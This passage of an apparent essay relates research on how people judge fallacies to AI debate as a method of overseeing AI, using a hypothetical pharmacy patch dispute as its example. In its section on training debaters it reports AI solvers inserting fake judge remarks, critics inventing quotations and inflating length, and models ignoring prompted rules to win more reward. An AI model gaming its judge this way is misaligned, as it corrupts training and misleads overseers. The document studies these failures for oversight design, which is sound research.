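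The ratings can help a developer decide which fallacies to focus on. Overseers will probably readily accept that threats and shifting the burden of proof are unreasonable. They may need training or software warnings to deal with tu quoque and to tell a real reductio from an imitation.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

Even when people's judgments match the rules, they may rest on different reasons. *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (De Angelis, 2012) gives the example of a child who asks for a bigger allowance and a parent who threatens to box the child's ears. Under the freedom rule, the threat is a fallacy because it stops the child from putting forward a standpoint. A pupil might give it a 1 simply because it is wrong to hit children. In another dialogue, a student who hears that a graduation ceremony cannot go ahead replies that the whole family is already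 invited. A pupil may object to the pressure, which is what makes the reply a fallacy under the rule, or merely find the reply irrelevant.

The scale may also have encouraged a different idea of reasonableness from the theory's. According to De Angelis, a move either breaks a rule or does not, and the experts who checked the dialogues judged them that way, but the pupils had seven degrees to choose from. The researchers answer in the 2009 book that the theory defines reasonableness precisely and that the ratings matched their predictions. De Angelis correctly replies that the participants may have meant something else by the word, however well the theory defines it.

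De Angelis proposes looking for cases where people approve of breaking a rule. For example, a politician in a television debate before a local election declines to defend her party's record in national government because time is short and she wants to talk about the town. This arguably breaks the obligation-to-defend rule, but many viewers might find it sensible. Testing such cases would reveal more than testing another set of threats and insults, which people can condemn for many reasons. It would also be relevant to debates with a turn limit, where Bob may want to skip a side issue to present his best evidence.

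Research on the everyday meaning of the word makes De Angelis's worry more serious. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked 239 people online for three words to describe someone who behaves rationally and three for someone who behaves reasonably. Both lists included thoughtfulness, calmness and intelligence, but people associated "rational" more with logic and analysis, and "reasonable" more with honesty, fairness and kindness.

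Participants drew a similar contrast in games with money. In one game, a player receives ten dollars and decides how much to give to a stranger. Participants expected a reasonable player to give more than a rational one. In another, each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational person to do so. Participants also distinguished being reasonable from being kind, since they thought it reasonable, but not kind, to stop cooperating with someone who had not cooperated in return.

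Grossmann and colleagues found similar differences in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts and among bankers, street merchants and villagers in Pakistan. They did not study Dutch, the language of most of the Amsterdam experiments. In *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries, including the Netherlands, and found a common core in how they understood reasonableness. This makes it more plausible that the Dutch pupils also had fairness in mind, though it does not show how much fairness influenced their ratings. The pupils cannot have judged by considerateness alone, because they gave high ratings to blunt replies that were to the point.

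The difference matters if an overseer rates how reasonable the debaters are instead of deciding who is right. Suppose Alice answers every question patiently, concedes a few small points and thanks Bob for his concerns, while Bob says only that her standpoint is false and points to an order with two different totals. An overseer might well call Alice more reasonable, even though her patch would send out wrong invoices. If these ratings also determined the rewards in training, the models could learn to be agreeable instead of correct.

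When Grossmann and colleagues asked whom people would want to act for them in games, negotiations and legal disputes, participants tended to choose a rational person for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side. This suggests they did not think reasonableness would best serve their own interests. An overseer should therefore judge separately whether a debater broke a rule and whether the evidence supports the standpoint.

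Other influences have little to do with either question. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment by Christopher Jaeger in which 99 Americans judged whether someone had been negligent. Their judgments depended on whether 10 or 90 per cent of other people would have taken the same precaution, but not on whether the precaution was worth its cost. The instructions mentioned "ordinary care", which may have drawn their attention to what is usual. An overseer might similarly accept Alice's tests as reasonable because most developers run the same ones, even if those tests cannot detect the fault in question.

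Knowing the outcome can also change the verdict. In a study by Susan and Gary LaBine, mock jurors judged how therapists had assessed a patient's dangerousness. Of those told that the patient had later become violent, 24 per cent found the therapist negligent, compared with 6 per cent of those told that there had been no violence. Those told of violence also rated the therapist's actions as less reasonable. An overseer who has just seen the two programs return different totals may likewise think worse of everything Alice said before, including her fair replies. It would be safer to record any judgement of the debaters' conduct before running the test.

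## When a fallacy is disguised or suits the judge's opinion

Pupils in the Amsterdam experiments rated open threats and personal attacks as very unreasonable. Yet people often threaten and insult each other in real arguments, and listeners often don't seem to notice anything wrong. In *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015) ask why speakers would use a move they can expect others to reject. Drawing on the theory of strategic manoeuvring, they propose that speakers disguise such moves as sound ones, and they ran new experiments to test this.

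### Personal attacks that look like questions about expertise

When speakers present themselves as experts, critical questions about their expertise are unavoidably personal. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, suggests this is why an abusive attack can pass for a fair question.

Garssen's example comes from Dutch television in January 2007. A journalist said that a famous lawyer was morally wrong to represent a man after representing that man's enemy. The lawyer replied on a news programme the same night that the journalist was a mere quizmaster who knew nothing about such matters. The journalist had not claimed any legal expertise for the lawyer to question. Garssen concludes that the attack was quite successful because neither the interviewer nor other commentators objected. But they may have noticed the fallacy and let it pass.

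In two experiments reported in *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012), van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels found that participants judged personal attacks less unreasonable when the attacks resembled critical questions about an expert. Van Eemeren and colleagues later added that ratings of the disguised attacks were close to 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, whereas open attacks usually score below 3. The disguise made people unsure whether the attacks were reasonable but did not convince them that they were.

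If Alice tells the overseer that Bob has never worked with a pharmacy's database, the overseer has to remember whether Bob relied on his own experience. In a long debate, that may be hard without a record of his arguments.

### Threats that look like advice

Someone who gives advice often points to the consequences of ignoring it, and so does someone who makes a threat, but the person making the threat controls those consequences. Van Eemeren and colleagues illustrate this with a woman whose neighbour denies that his dog barks much at night. In the open version of the threat, she says she will harm the dog unless he stops denying the barking. In the disguised version, she advises him to do something about the barking and adds that he surely wouldn't like somebody to harm his dog.

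Ninety-three secondary-school pupils aged 14 to 18 took part in a test of disguised threats. Each pupil read 42 three-turn dialogues and rated the last turn. Six dialogues covered each of seven types of move, including open threats, disguised threats, sound advice and other sound arguments. In one open threat, an employee who wants a promotion hints that he could reveal his employer's creative tax returns. In one disguised threat, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, because it would be a nuisance to look for another leading actress. In one piece of sound advice, a passenger warns a driver that he will get a ticket if he doesn't keep to the speed limit.

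The open threats were all indirect and nonviolent. Indirect threats had been the least objectionable kind in earlier experiments, so disguising them could make less difference. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new dialogues and 128 vocational students aged 17 to 31.

*And then you are left holding the baby!* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019) used a similar design to study ad consequentiam, the fallacy of denying a fact because it would be unwelcome. Here an ambiguous standpoint disguises the fallacy. In one dialogue, two people discuss whether men are more rational than women. Sanne says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because doing so would give men an advantage when they apply for jobs. Her reason is relevant if she means that people should not talk about rationality in this way, but not if she means that men are no more rational than women.

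The table gives the average ratings. The last column shows how far the disguise moved a fallacy's rating from that of its open form towards that of the sound arguments.

| Fallacy and participants | Open | Disguised | Sound arguments | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, 93 pupils | 2.81 | 4.39 | 5.46 | 60% |
| Threat, 128 students | 2.74 | 3.76 | 5.59 | 36% |
| Ad consequentiam, 31 adults | 2.10 | 3.13 | 5.34 | 32% |

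The difference between the open and disguised forms was statistically significant in all three experiments. The contrast between open and disguised threats explained 10 per cent of the variation in the pupils' ratings. Differences among all four kinds of move in the table, counting sound advice separately from other sound arguments, explained 36 per cent of the variation among the pupils, 40 per cent among the students and 48 per cent in the ad consequentiam experiment.

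Only the pupils rated a disguised fallacy above the midpoint. They found disguised threats about as reasonable as open allegations that an opponent had a hidden interest, which averaged 4.33. The adults still found the disguised ad consequentiam unreasonable. Van Eemeren and colleagues think a speaker can probably get away with a fallacy that seems even modestly reasonable. That is plausible, since listeners in a real conversation aren't asked to rate each remark, but the experiments did not test it.

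The size of the effect is also uncertain because each type of move had its own dialogues. The open and disguised threats therefore differed in content too, and blackmail over tax returns may seem worse than replacing an actress. The pupils may also have been right to hesitate. If the stage manager has no say in casting, the remark about another actress is an honest warning, and the pupils could not ask whether that was the case.

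Suppose Alice recommends approving the patch today because it would be a pity if Friday's invoices were late. This is advice if the old program cannot handle the number of orders, but it is a threat if Alice controls the invoicing schedule and would delay the invoices herself. An overseer could ask which is the case.

Disguising a fallacy as a legitimate move may work better than insinuating it. An experiment that compared insinuated personal attacks with openly stated ones found no sign that insinuation made them more effective in supporting disagreement.

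### Straw men and political agreement

The Amsterdam researchers avoided controversial topics so that participants' opinions would not influence their ratings. In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) instead used controversial topics to ask whether people are more likely to accept a straw man (an attack on a distorted version of someone's standpoint) when it supports their own politics.

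The 20 participants were left-wing, strongly interested in politics and between 21 and 34 years old. None had a background in argumentation theory, philosophy or cognitive science. They read 30 exchanges in English, which was a second language for 16 of them. In each exchange, a left-wing speaker replied to a right-wing one or the other way round. Twenty of the 30 replies contained a straw man, half from left-wing speakers and half from right-wing speakers.

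The straw men changed the scope of what the first speaker had said. In one exchange, the first speaker says the country should do more for refugees fleeing war. The second replies that the country cannot let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks, though the first speaker had not proposed doing so.

Seremeta and colleagues instructed the participants to rate the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, judging the speaker's reason and disregarding their own views. The participants still rated left-wing opening arguments an average of 3.22 points higher than right-wing ones, and left-wing replies 3.66 points higher. A straw man lowered the rating of a reply by only 0.85 points. Left-wing replies with a straw man averaged 6.01, compared with 3.12 for right-wing replies without one.

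The experiment cannot show that political agreement explains the whole difference of more than three points, because the right-wing arguments may also have been worse. One right-wing reply without a straw man tells a supporter of abortion rights not to "use the gender card to justify murder", which some right-wing readers might also consider a poor argument. Seremeta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no right-wing participants for comparison. Such a group would have shown whether the ratings reversed.

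The participants did not excuse straw men from their own side. A straw man lowered the scores of left-wing replies by 1.08 points and those of right-wing replies by 0.62. The second drop may have been smaller because right-wing replies already scored so low. Seremeta and colleagues had expected people to overlook distortions that suited them and notice the others.

They then interviewed the participants about their reasons for each rating. The participants identified fewer than half of the straw men, and the speaker's politics made no significant difference. Some may have noticed a distortion without mentioning it. But Seremeta and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for right-wing replies, since the participants had rated those replies low and wanted to justify their ratings. The distortions apparently affected many ratings even when participants couldn't say what was wrong.

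Before the ratings, the participants took a memory test. Each argument appeared on the screen for about seven seconds. In the exchanges with a straw man, the participants then answered a yes-or-no question about the first speaker's argument. Across the whole test, they made more mistakes when the question distorted what a speaker had said. The distortion may have affected their memory, but people may also find it easier to confirm a true statement than to reject a false one. The participants' political views did not significantly affect their accuracy.

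### Instructions to think harder

People might also accept fallacies because they don't make enough effort. Researchers tested this with 58 Finnish volunteers aged 17 to 62, most of whom knew nothing about argument analysis. The volunteers read 120 short arguments and classified each as strong or weak. One argument was that cat owners are more easygoing than other people because petting cats relieves stress.

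Halfway through, the researchers asked 30 of the volunteers to rely on their first impressions and the other 28 to reason carefully. They told each group that its way of thinking usually gave the most accurate results. The analysis included only the 53 fallacies and 29 reasonable arguments on which three experts agreed.

The volunteers told to rely on first impressions answered faster, while those told to reason carefully seemed to slow down. Neither instruction had a significant effect on the number of mistakes. But the volunteers made very few mistakes from the start, so careful thinking could not have reduced them much. They may also have been thinking carefully already because they knew they were taking part in a university study of reasoning.

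The researchers also recorded how each volunteer moved the mouse towards "strong" or "weak". When people answered wrongly, the cursor tended to drift towards the right answer first. The drift towards the wrong answer was weaker when they answered correctly. The researchers suggest that people sensed the flaw intuitively even when they accepted a fallacy. This would fit the straw man experiment, in which people lowered their ratings without naming the distortion. But the cursor's path shows only hesitation, which may have many causes.

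The experiment used arguments only a sentence or two long. A careful overseer might do much better than a hasty one when a word changes meaning over twenty turns, but the experiment did not test this.

### What a staged dialogue could change

Researchers wrote all these texts, and most of the readers had no training in argumentation, so the results do not measure how people would fare against a capable AI arguer. It could try thousands of disguises and choose the one most likely to work on a particular overseer. An equally capable opponent might expose the disguise, but none of the experiments included an opponent who replied to the fallacy. In the Amsterdam and straw man experiments, the dialogue ended with the fallacious move, and the Finnish arguments had only one speaker.

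An opponent could be especially useful against disguises that depend on wording, because a specific question can often expose them. If Alice attacks Bob's expertise, he can ask where he relied on it, and the record of his arguments will show whether he did. If she gives a warning, he can ask who would cause the harm. If her standpoint is ambiguous, the parties can agree on its meaning in the opening stage.

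The ad consequentiam experiment suggests that agreeing on the meaning may not be enough. A short introduction to each dialogue made it clear that the dispute was about a fact, such as whether men are more rational than women. Participants still rated the disguised fallacies a point higher than the open ones. The researchers did not compare these dialogues with versions without an introduction, so the introduction may have helped somewhat.

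A record of the original standpoint has the same limitation against a straw man. Suppose Bob warns that the patch gets some orders wrong, and Alice replies that it is absurd to say the patch gets every order wrong. The record would show that Bob said "some". But Seremeta and colleagues displayed both arguments together during the ratings and interviews, and participants still identified fewer than half of the straw men. Someone probably has to point out the change. Bob could do so by quoting both words, and software could flag a change this simple. Participants in the experiment received no such help.

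Even if Bob exposed every straw man, the overseer's opinions could influence the verdict. In the ratings, the gap between left-wing and right-wing replies was about four times as large as the effect of a straw man. This gap appeared even though everyone was told to disregard their personal views, and nobody knows how large it would have been without that instruction. A designer could hide which debater said what while the overseer decides whether "some" and "every" mean the same thing. This might make that decision fairer, but none of these experiments tested it. An agreed test, such as running both programs, would be a safer way to reach the verdict because its result does not depend on what the overseer wants to believe. Experiments with AI debaters have measured the influence of judges' prior beliefs more directly.

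When the problem is a lack of effort, a specific task may help more than a general instruction to think carefully. In an experiment Shaw published in 1996, people who criticised arguments mostly questioned whether the reasons were true, not whether they supported the conclusion. They did better when they had to rate the truth of the reasons and the strength of the argument separately. A staged dialogue could require the overseer to judge each premise and its link to the standpoint separately.

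## What debate experiments show about judges and rules

In the experiments on fallacies, people mostly rated single moves. In experiments on AI debate, a judge reads a whole exchange and gives a verdict. Researchers pick questions with known answers, so they can count the wrong verdicts.

In experiments from 2022 to 2024, debate helped judges mainly when the debaters knew something that the judge did not. According to Kenton and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate between people did not help judges answer hard questions about a story. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, which ran to between 5,000 and 8,000 words according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In *Debating with More Persuasive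 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI debaters succeeded too, and human judges were right up to 88 per cent of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* included tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and on these, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to report that training the debaters made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had failed.

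Debate helps a judge who cannot see the story partly because the debaters quote from it. The pharmacy's overseer has a different problem, because they can look at the code but do not understand it.

### Human judges and unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is a larger study by Carro and many of the colleagues from the 2025 study of debaters' own beliefs. The researchers hid no text from the judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as quantum computers and mirror molecules. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words and could not see what the other was writing in the same round.

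Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions across five experiments. The judges came from an online recruitment platform, and each took part in one session. They chose a statement, rated their confidence, read the debate and chose again.

Among people who read a debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant change. Among those who dealt with a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not significant.

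The debate group started, by bad luck, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two statements. The other groups started at 50 to 52 per cent, so part of the debate group's rise may be a return to the average. The percentages imply that there were only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. In groups this small, a nine-point gap between the final scores could easily arise by chance.

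Other results in the study make it more likely that the benefit is real. Two further groups improved after reading a debate but before discussing it, one from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and the other from 50.5 to 54.3. Neither rise was significant on its own. Together, the three groups went from roughly 48 to 59 per cent. This improvement is worthwhile, but a judge who is wrong four times in ten is still too unreliable to approve patches for a hospital.

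Judges' confidence helps a little in identifying which answers are right. In the solo group and the group that later discussed the debate with others, judges gave the right answer 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate. Of the 28 per cent of answers given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three quarters were right. An overseer with low confidence could record a dispute as unresolved instead of guessing.

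Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement helps people judge a related one. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first statement before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related one afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance. They suggest that the benefit transfers, because this group's final score was almost the same as that of people who judged the debated statement itself. But the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit transfers.

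### Why each debater had to keep one position

Carro and colleagues made each debater defend a general position as well as its specific statement. They did this because developers train models to be truthful, so a model defending a false statement might drift towards the true one while keeping the wording of its own statement.

One pair of statements about a McKinsey forecast shows how this could happen. In the true statement, McKinsey predicts 2,000 to 5,000 operational quantum computers by 2030, while in the false one it predicts that the first will appear by then. A debater defending the false statement could say that "operational" means useful to ordinary businesses and accept that thousands of less useful machines will exist. Both debaters would then be describing much the same future, and the judge would be choosing between two wordings. The requirement prevents this because the debater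 must also maintain that nobody has yet built an operational quantum computer.

In a critical discussion, the confrontation stage would settle this by establishing which standpoint is in dispute, and the language use rule would forbid the shift in meaning. Here the experimenters assigned the position in advance, and the debaters could not give it up even if they lost the argument.

The requirement may also have made the judge's task easier. Someone who denies that any quantum computer exists gives the opponent more to attack than someone who disputes a forecast. Every debate in the study had the requirement, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from it.

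### Judges with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people often have firm views. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less effectively than surgical masks. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, each with three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

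| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The sceptics also gained five from consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant for them.

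Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by making them more likely to keep a right answer. They changed from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a mainstream judge who had been right, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5 per cent of the time. Consultants were assigned a side at random, as in earlier experiments, so consultancy was again an easy baseline to beat.

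Judges were also less overconfident after debates than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5² = 0.25, so judges' confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than that.

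### Fallacies in a debate with a known answer

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the fallacy rules. It used four detective stories, and in each debate one AI debater accused the real culprit while the other accused an innocent suspect.

The debates had three stages, with one speech per side in each. The debaters first described the facts without accusing anyone, then made their accusations, and finally answered each other. The first stage looks like the opening of a critical discussion, but each debater presented the facts that suited its own side, and the two did not agree on any of them.

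Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to include a persuasive trick. One version contained fallacies such as a straw man, a false dilemma or a circular argument. Other versions used technical jargon, greater length, or "anchoring", which exploits people's tendency to rely too much on what they hear first. They applied each trick to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. The 369 participants who passed the quality checks each judged one debate.

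Overall, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The first speaker won 67 per cent of the time when it used a trick and 50 per cent when its opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is about half that difference. For fallacies alone, the estimated shift was 7.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval −3.9 to 18.0). Because this interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish that fallacies changed verdicts, though a harmful effect is more likely than none.

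The effect might be smaller in a real debate, where an opponent could answer the tricks. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged. If Alice's new speech misrepresented Bob, he could not point it out, because his rebuttal answered an earlier version of her speech. They also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the trick and none away from it, so the results cover only tricks that had already swayed an AI judge.

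After giving their verdicts, participants said which side they thought had been biased. The 88 who identified it correctly had ruled for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have helped them resist it. But participants who had just ruled against a debater may also have been quicker to call that debater biased.

Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This apparent advantage for the first speaker may come from the detective stories themselves, because there were only four and each kept the same speaking order throughout. By contrast, the AI judge in Carro's 2025 experiment favoured the second speaker.

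### Panels and votes

Asking several judges can reduce the influence of a single judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues used the individual answers of people who had read a debate to calculate how small panels of them would have voted. A simple majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 43.1 per cent before the debate. When confident judges' votes counted more, the panels were right 65.3 per cent of the time, up from 45.8 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant.

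Simple arithmetic explains why voting can help. If three judges make independent decisions and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.6 this gives about 0.65, but for *p* = 0.4 it gives only 0.35. Voting raises accuracy if each judge is right more than half the time and lowers it if each is right less often, so a debate first has to bring individual accuracy above 50 per cent.

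In one experiment, discussing the debate with each other did not make judges more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. An overseer with limited time could collect separate verdicts and skip the discussion.

The independence condition is hard to meet. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight, and a vote cannot remove an error that most of the panel shares. Carro and colleagues describe a related theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk because its members are less likely to make the same mistakes.

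Carro and colleagues tested part of this idea on AI judges. The judges' instructions gave some a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those with the false belief corrected a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. These panels also had different simulated personalities, so the mix of models may not fully explain the results.

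When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. A critical discussion aims at agreement between the parties, but these results give no reason to require it from the judges as well.

### When the judge is a weaker AI model

Developers want to use AI judges for training because people are too slow to judge millions of answers. In tests without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after it read Carro and colleagues' debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

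Most of these models already contained many of the facts, so they had less to gain from debate than the human judges did. That cannot explain why Gemma lost a third of its correct answers. A weak judge may be more accurate without a debate if it cannot tell which side argues better.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The critic in their debates could agree with the proposed solution. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, scores were 7 to 16 points higher than with consultancy. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

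The critic's superior judgement explained only part of the result, because the judge also had to check what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 91 to 100 per cent of the correct verdicts that followed a full debate. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31 per cent after a debate. It tended to summarise the critic's speech as if reporting a witness's testimony.

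An overseer could make the same mistake by choosing whoever sounds surer when Alice and Bob disagree. To prevent this, a protocol's rules could require judges to record which claim they checked and how.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's verdict after the critic's first speech matched its verdict after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. One good criticism seems to be enough for programs and puzzles that the judge can inspect, but a dispute about what counts as a valid order might need more.

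Five pairings are too few to establish a general law. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and now described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The two explanations are compatible, because a judge needs some ability to check a critic's claims.

### Training debaters to persuade a judge

Unlike debaters in training, the debaters in these experiments did not learn from the verdicts. A model that practises against the same judge thousands of times can learn that judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues studied whether an opponent prevents this.

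The researchers used mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American competition for school pupils. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family both wrote solutions as the solver and attacked them as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and did not change during training. It judged each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution six of the eight times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

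For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge and no critic. They trained another with a program that checked its final answers against the correct ones, to see how much the model could learn from perfect feedback. The table shows the highest accuracy each solver reached on problems it had not trained on.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver and judge | 72.6% |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% |
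| Solver and verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the ordinary judge and perfect feedback:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that the accuracy lasted. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, although the judge kept giving it higher rewards. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising rewards and would not know when to stop training.

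The solver had learned to exploit the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's own responses shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, and the judge remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

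Kenton and colleagues measured this ability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Ordinary accuracy can make a bad judge look good. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 75 per cent of the time but has a coefficient of 0.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotes from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached without a reply. The reply had not helped the stronger judge. An overseer who can check little alone may therefore need a longer exchange than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest.

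An invented quotation is a form of straw man. Software could catch it by comparing the quoted words with the solution, as some debate protocols already do for quotations from stories. The experiment did not include such a check.

### Word limits and judge exploitation

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the study that accuracy collapsed.

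The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit. This stopped the critic from dominating and kept the solver's accuracy stable. At 150 words, though, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and still sometimes gained the advantage.

The word limit can make arguments less clear. A critic with 150 words can point out that a solution divides by zero, but may not have room to explain why a long proof fails in one unusual case. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge might have benefited from some of the longer explanations. For the pharmacy, a limit on prose could exempt evidence that a program can check, such as Bob's three-line order and the two totals.

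Instructions were much less effective than the penalty. As training went on, the critic rarely conceded, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Similarly, a solver prompted to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. Models may stop following a rule of discussion during training if the rule appears only in the prompt and breaking it increases their reward.

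Allowing draws did not solve the problem either. Preliminary debates with draws did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse. Kenton and colleagues give few details, so the reason is unclear, but the result is a reason not to assume that giving half a point for an unresolved dispute would be harmless in training.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less reassuring. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, leaving it little to learn about mathematics. However, their own early runs suggest that a critic will exploit the judge unless the designer restricts it.

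How much this matters depends on the purpose of the debate. Kenton and colleagues use only the solver's first answer after training, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic if it improves that answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. An overseer who reads Bob's objections to decide about a patch cannot be as tolerant, because spurious objections could lead the overseer to reject a good patch or miss the real fault in a bad one.

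### The constraints in these experiments

Most of these studies restricted the debaters in some way, and several restrictions resemble parts of a critical discussion.

| Study | Constraint | Closest part of pragma-dialectics | Comparison without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Each debater keeps to one general position | Fixing the dispute in the confrontation stage | None reported |
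| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters cite sources for their evidence | Agreed starting points | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Debaters describe the facts before accusing anyone | Opening stage | None reported |
| Elasky and colleagues | The critic may agree with the solution | Withdrawing a doubt | None reported |
| Kenton and colleagues | Critiques have a word limit | None | Early runs in which the critic took over |

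The word limit is the clearest evidence that a constraint on the debaters can determine whether training succeeds. Neither Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's list of ten rules nor their list of fifteen includes one. They may not have needed it, because they wrote for people, who eventually tire of talking and listening.

The closest evidence on their own rules is the uncertain 7.1-point effect of fallacies in the detective debates. It suggests how much worse judges might decide when a debater breaks the rules and nobody objects. It does not show whether judges would decide better if an opponent or a program enforced the rules, and none of these experiments varied only the enforcement.

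## Enforcing the rules and testing whether they help

An experiment that varied only rule enforcement would first need a way to enforce the rules. When Alice turned Bob's warning about "some orders" into a claim about "every order", she broke the standpoint rule. Bob can object to such a move, the overseer can rule against it, a separate AI model can act as referee, or software can reject it before anyone reads it.

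### Four ways to enforce a rule

Relying on Bob to enforce the rules takes the least extra work, because he knows what he said and wants to win. But each objection uses words he needs for his own case, and he gains just as much from objecting when Alice hasn't broken a rule.

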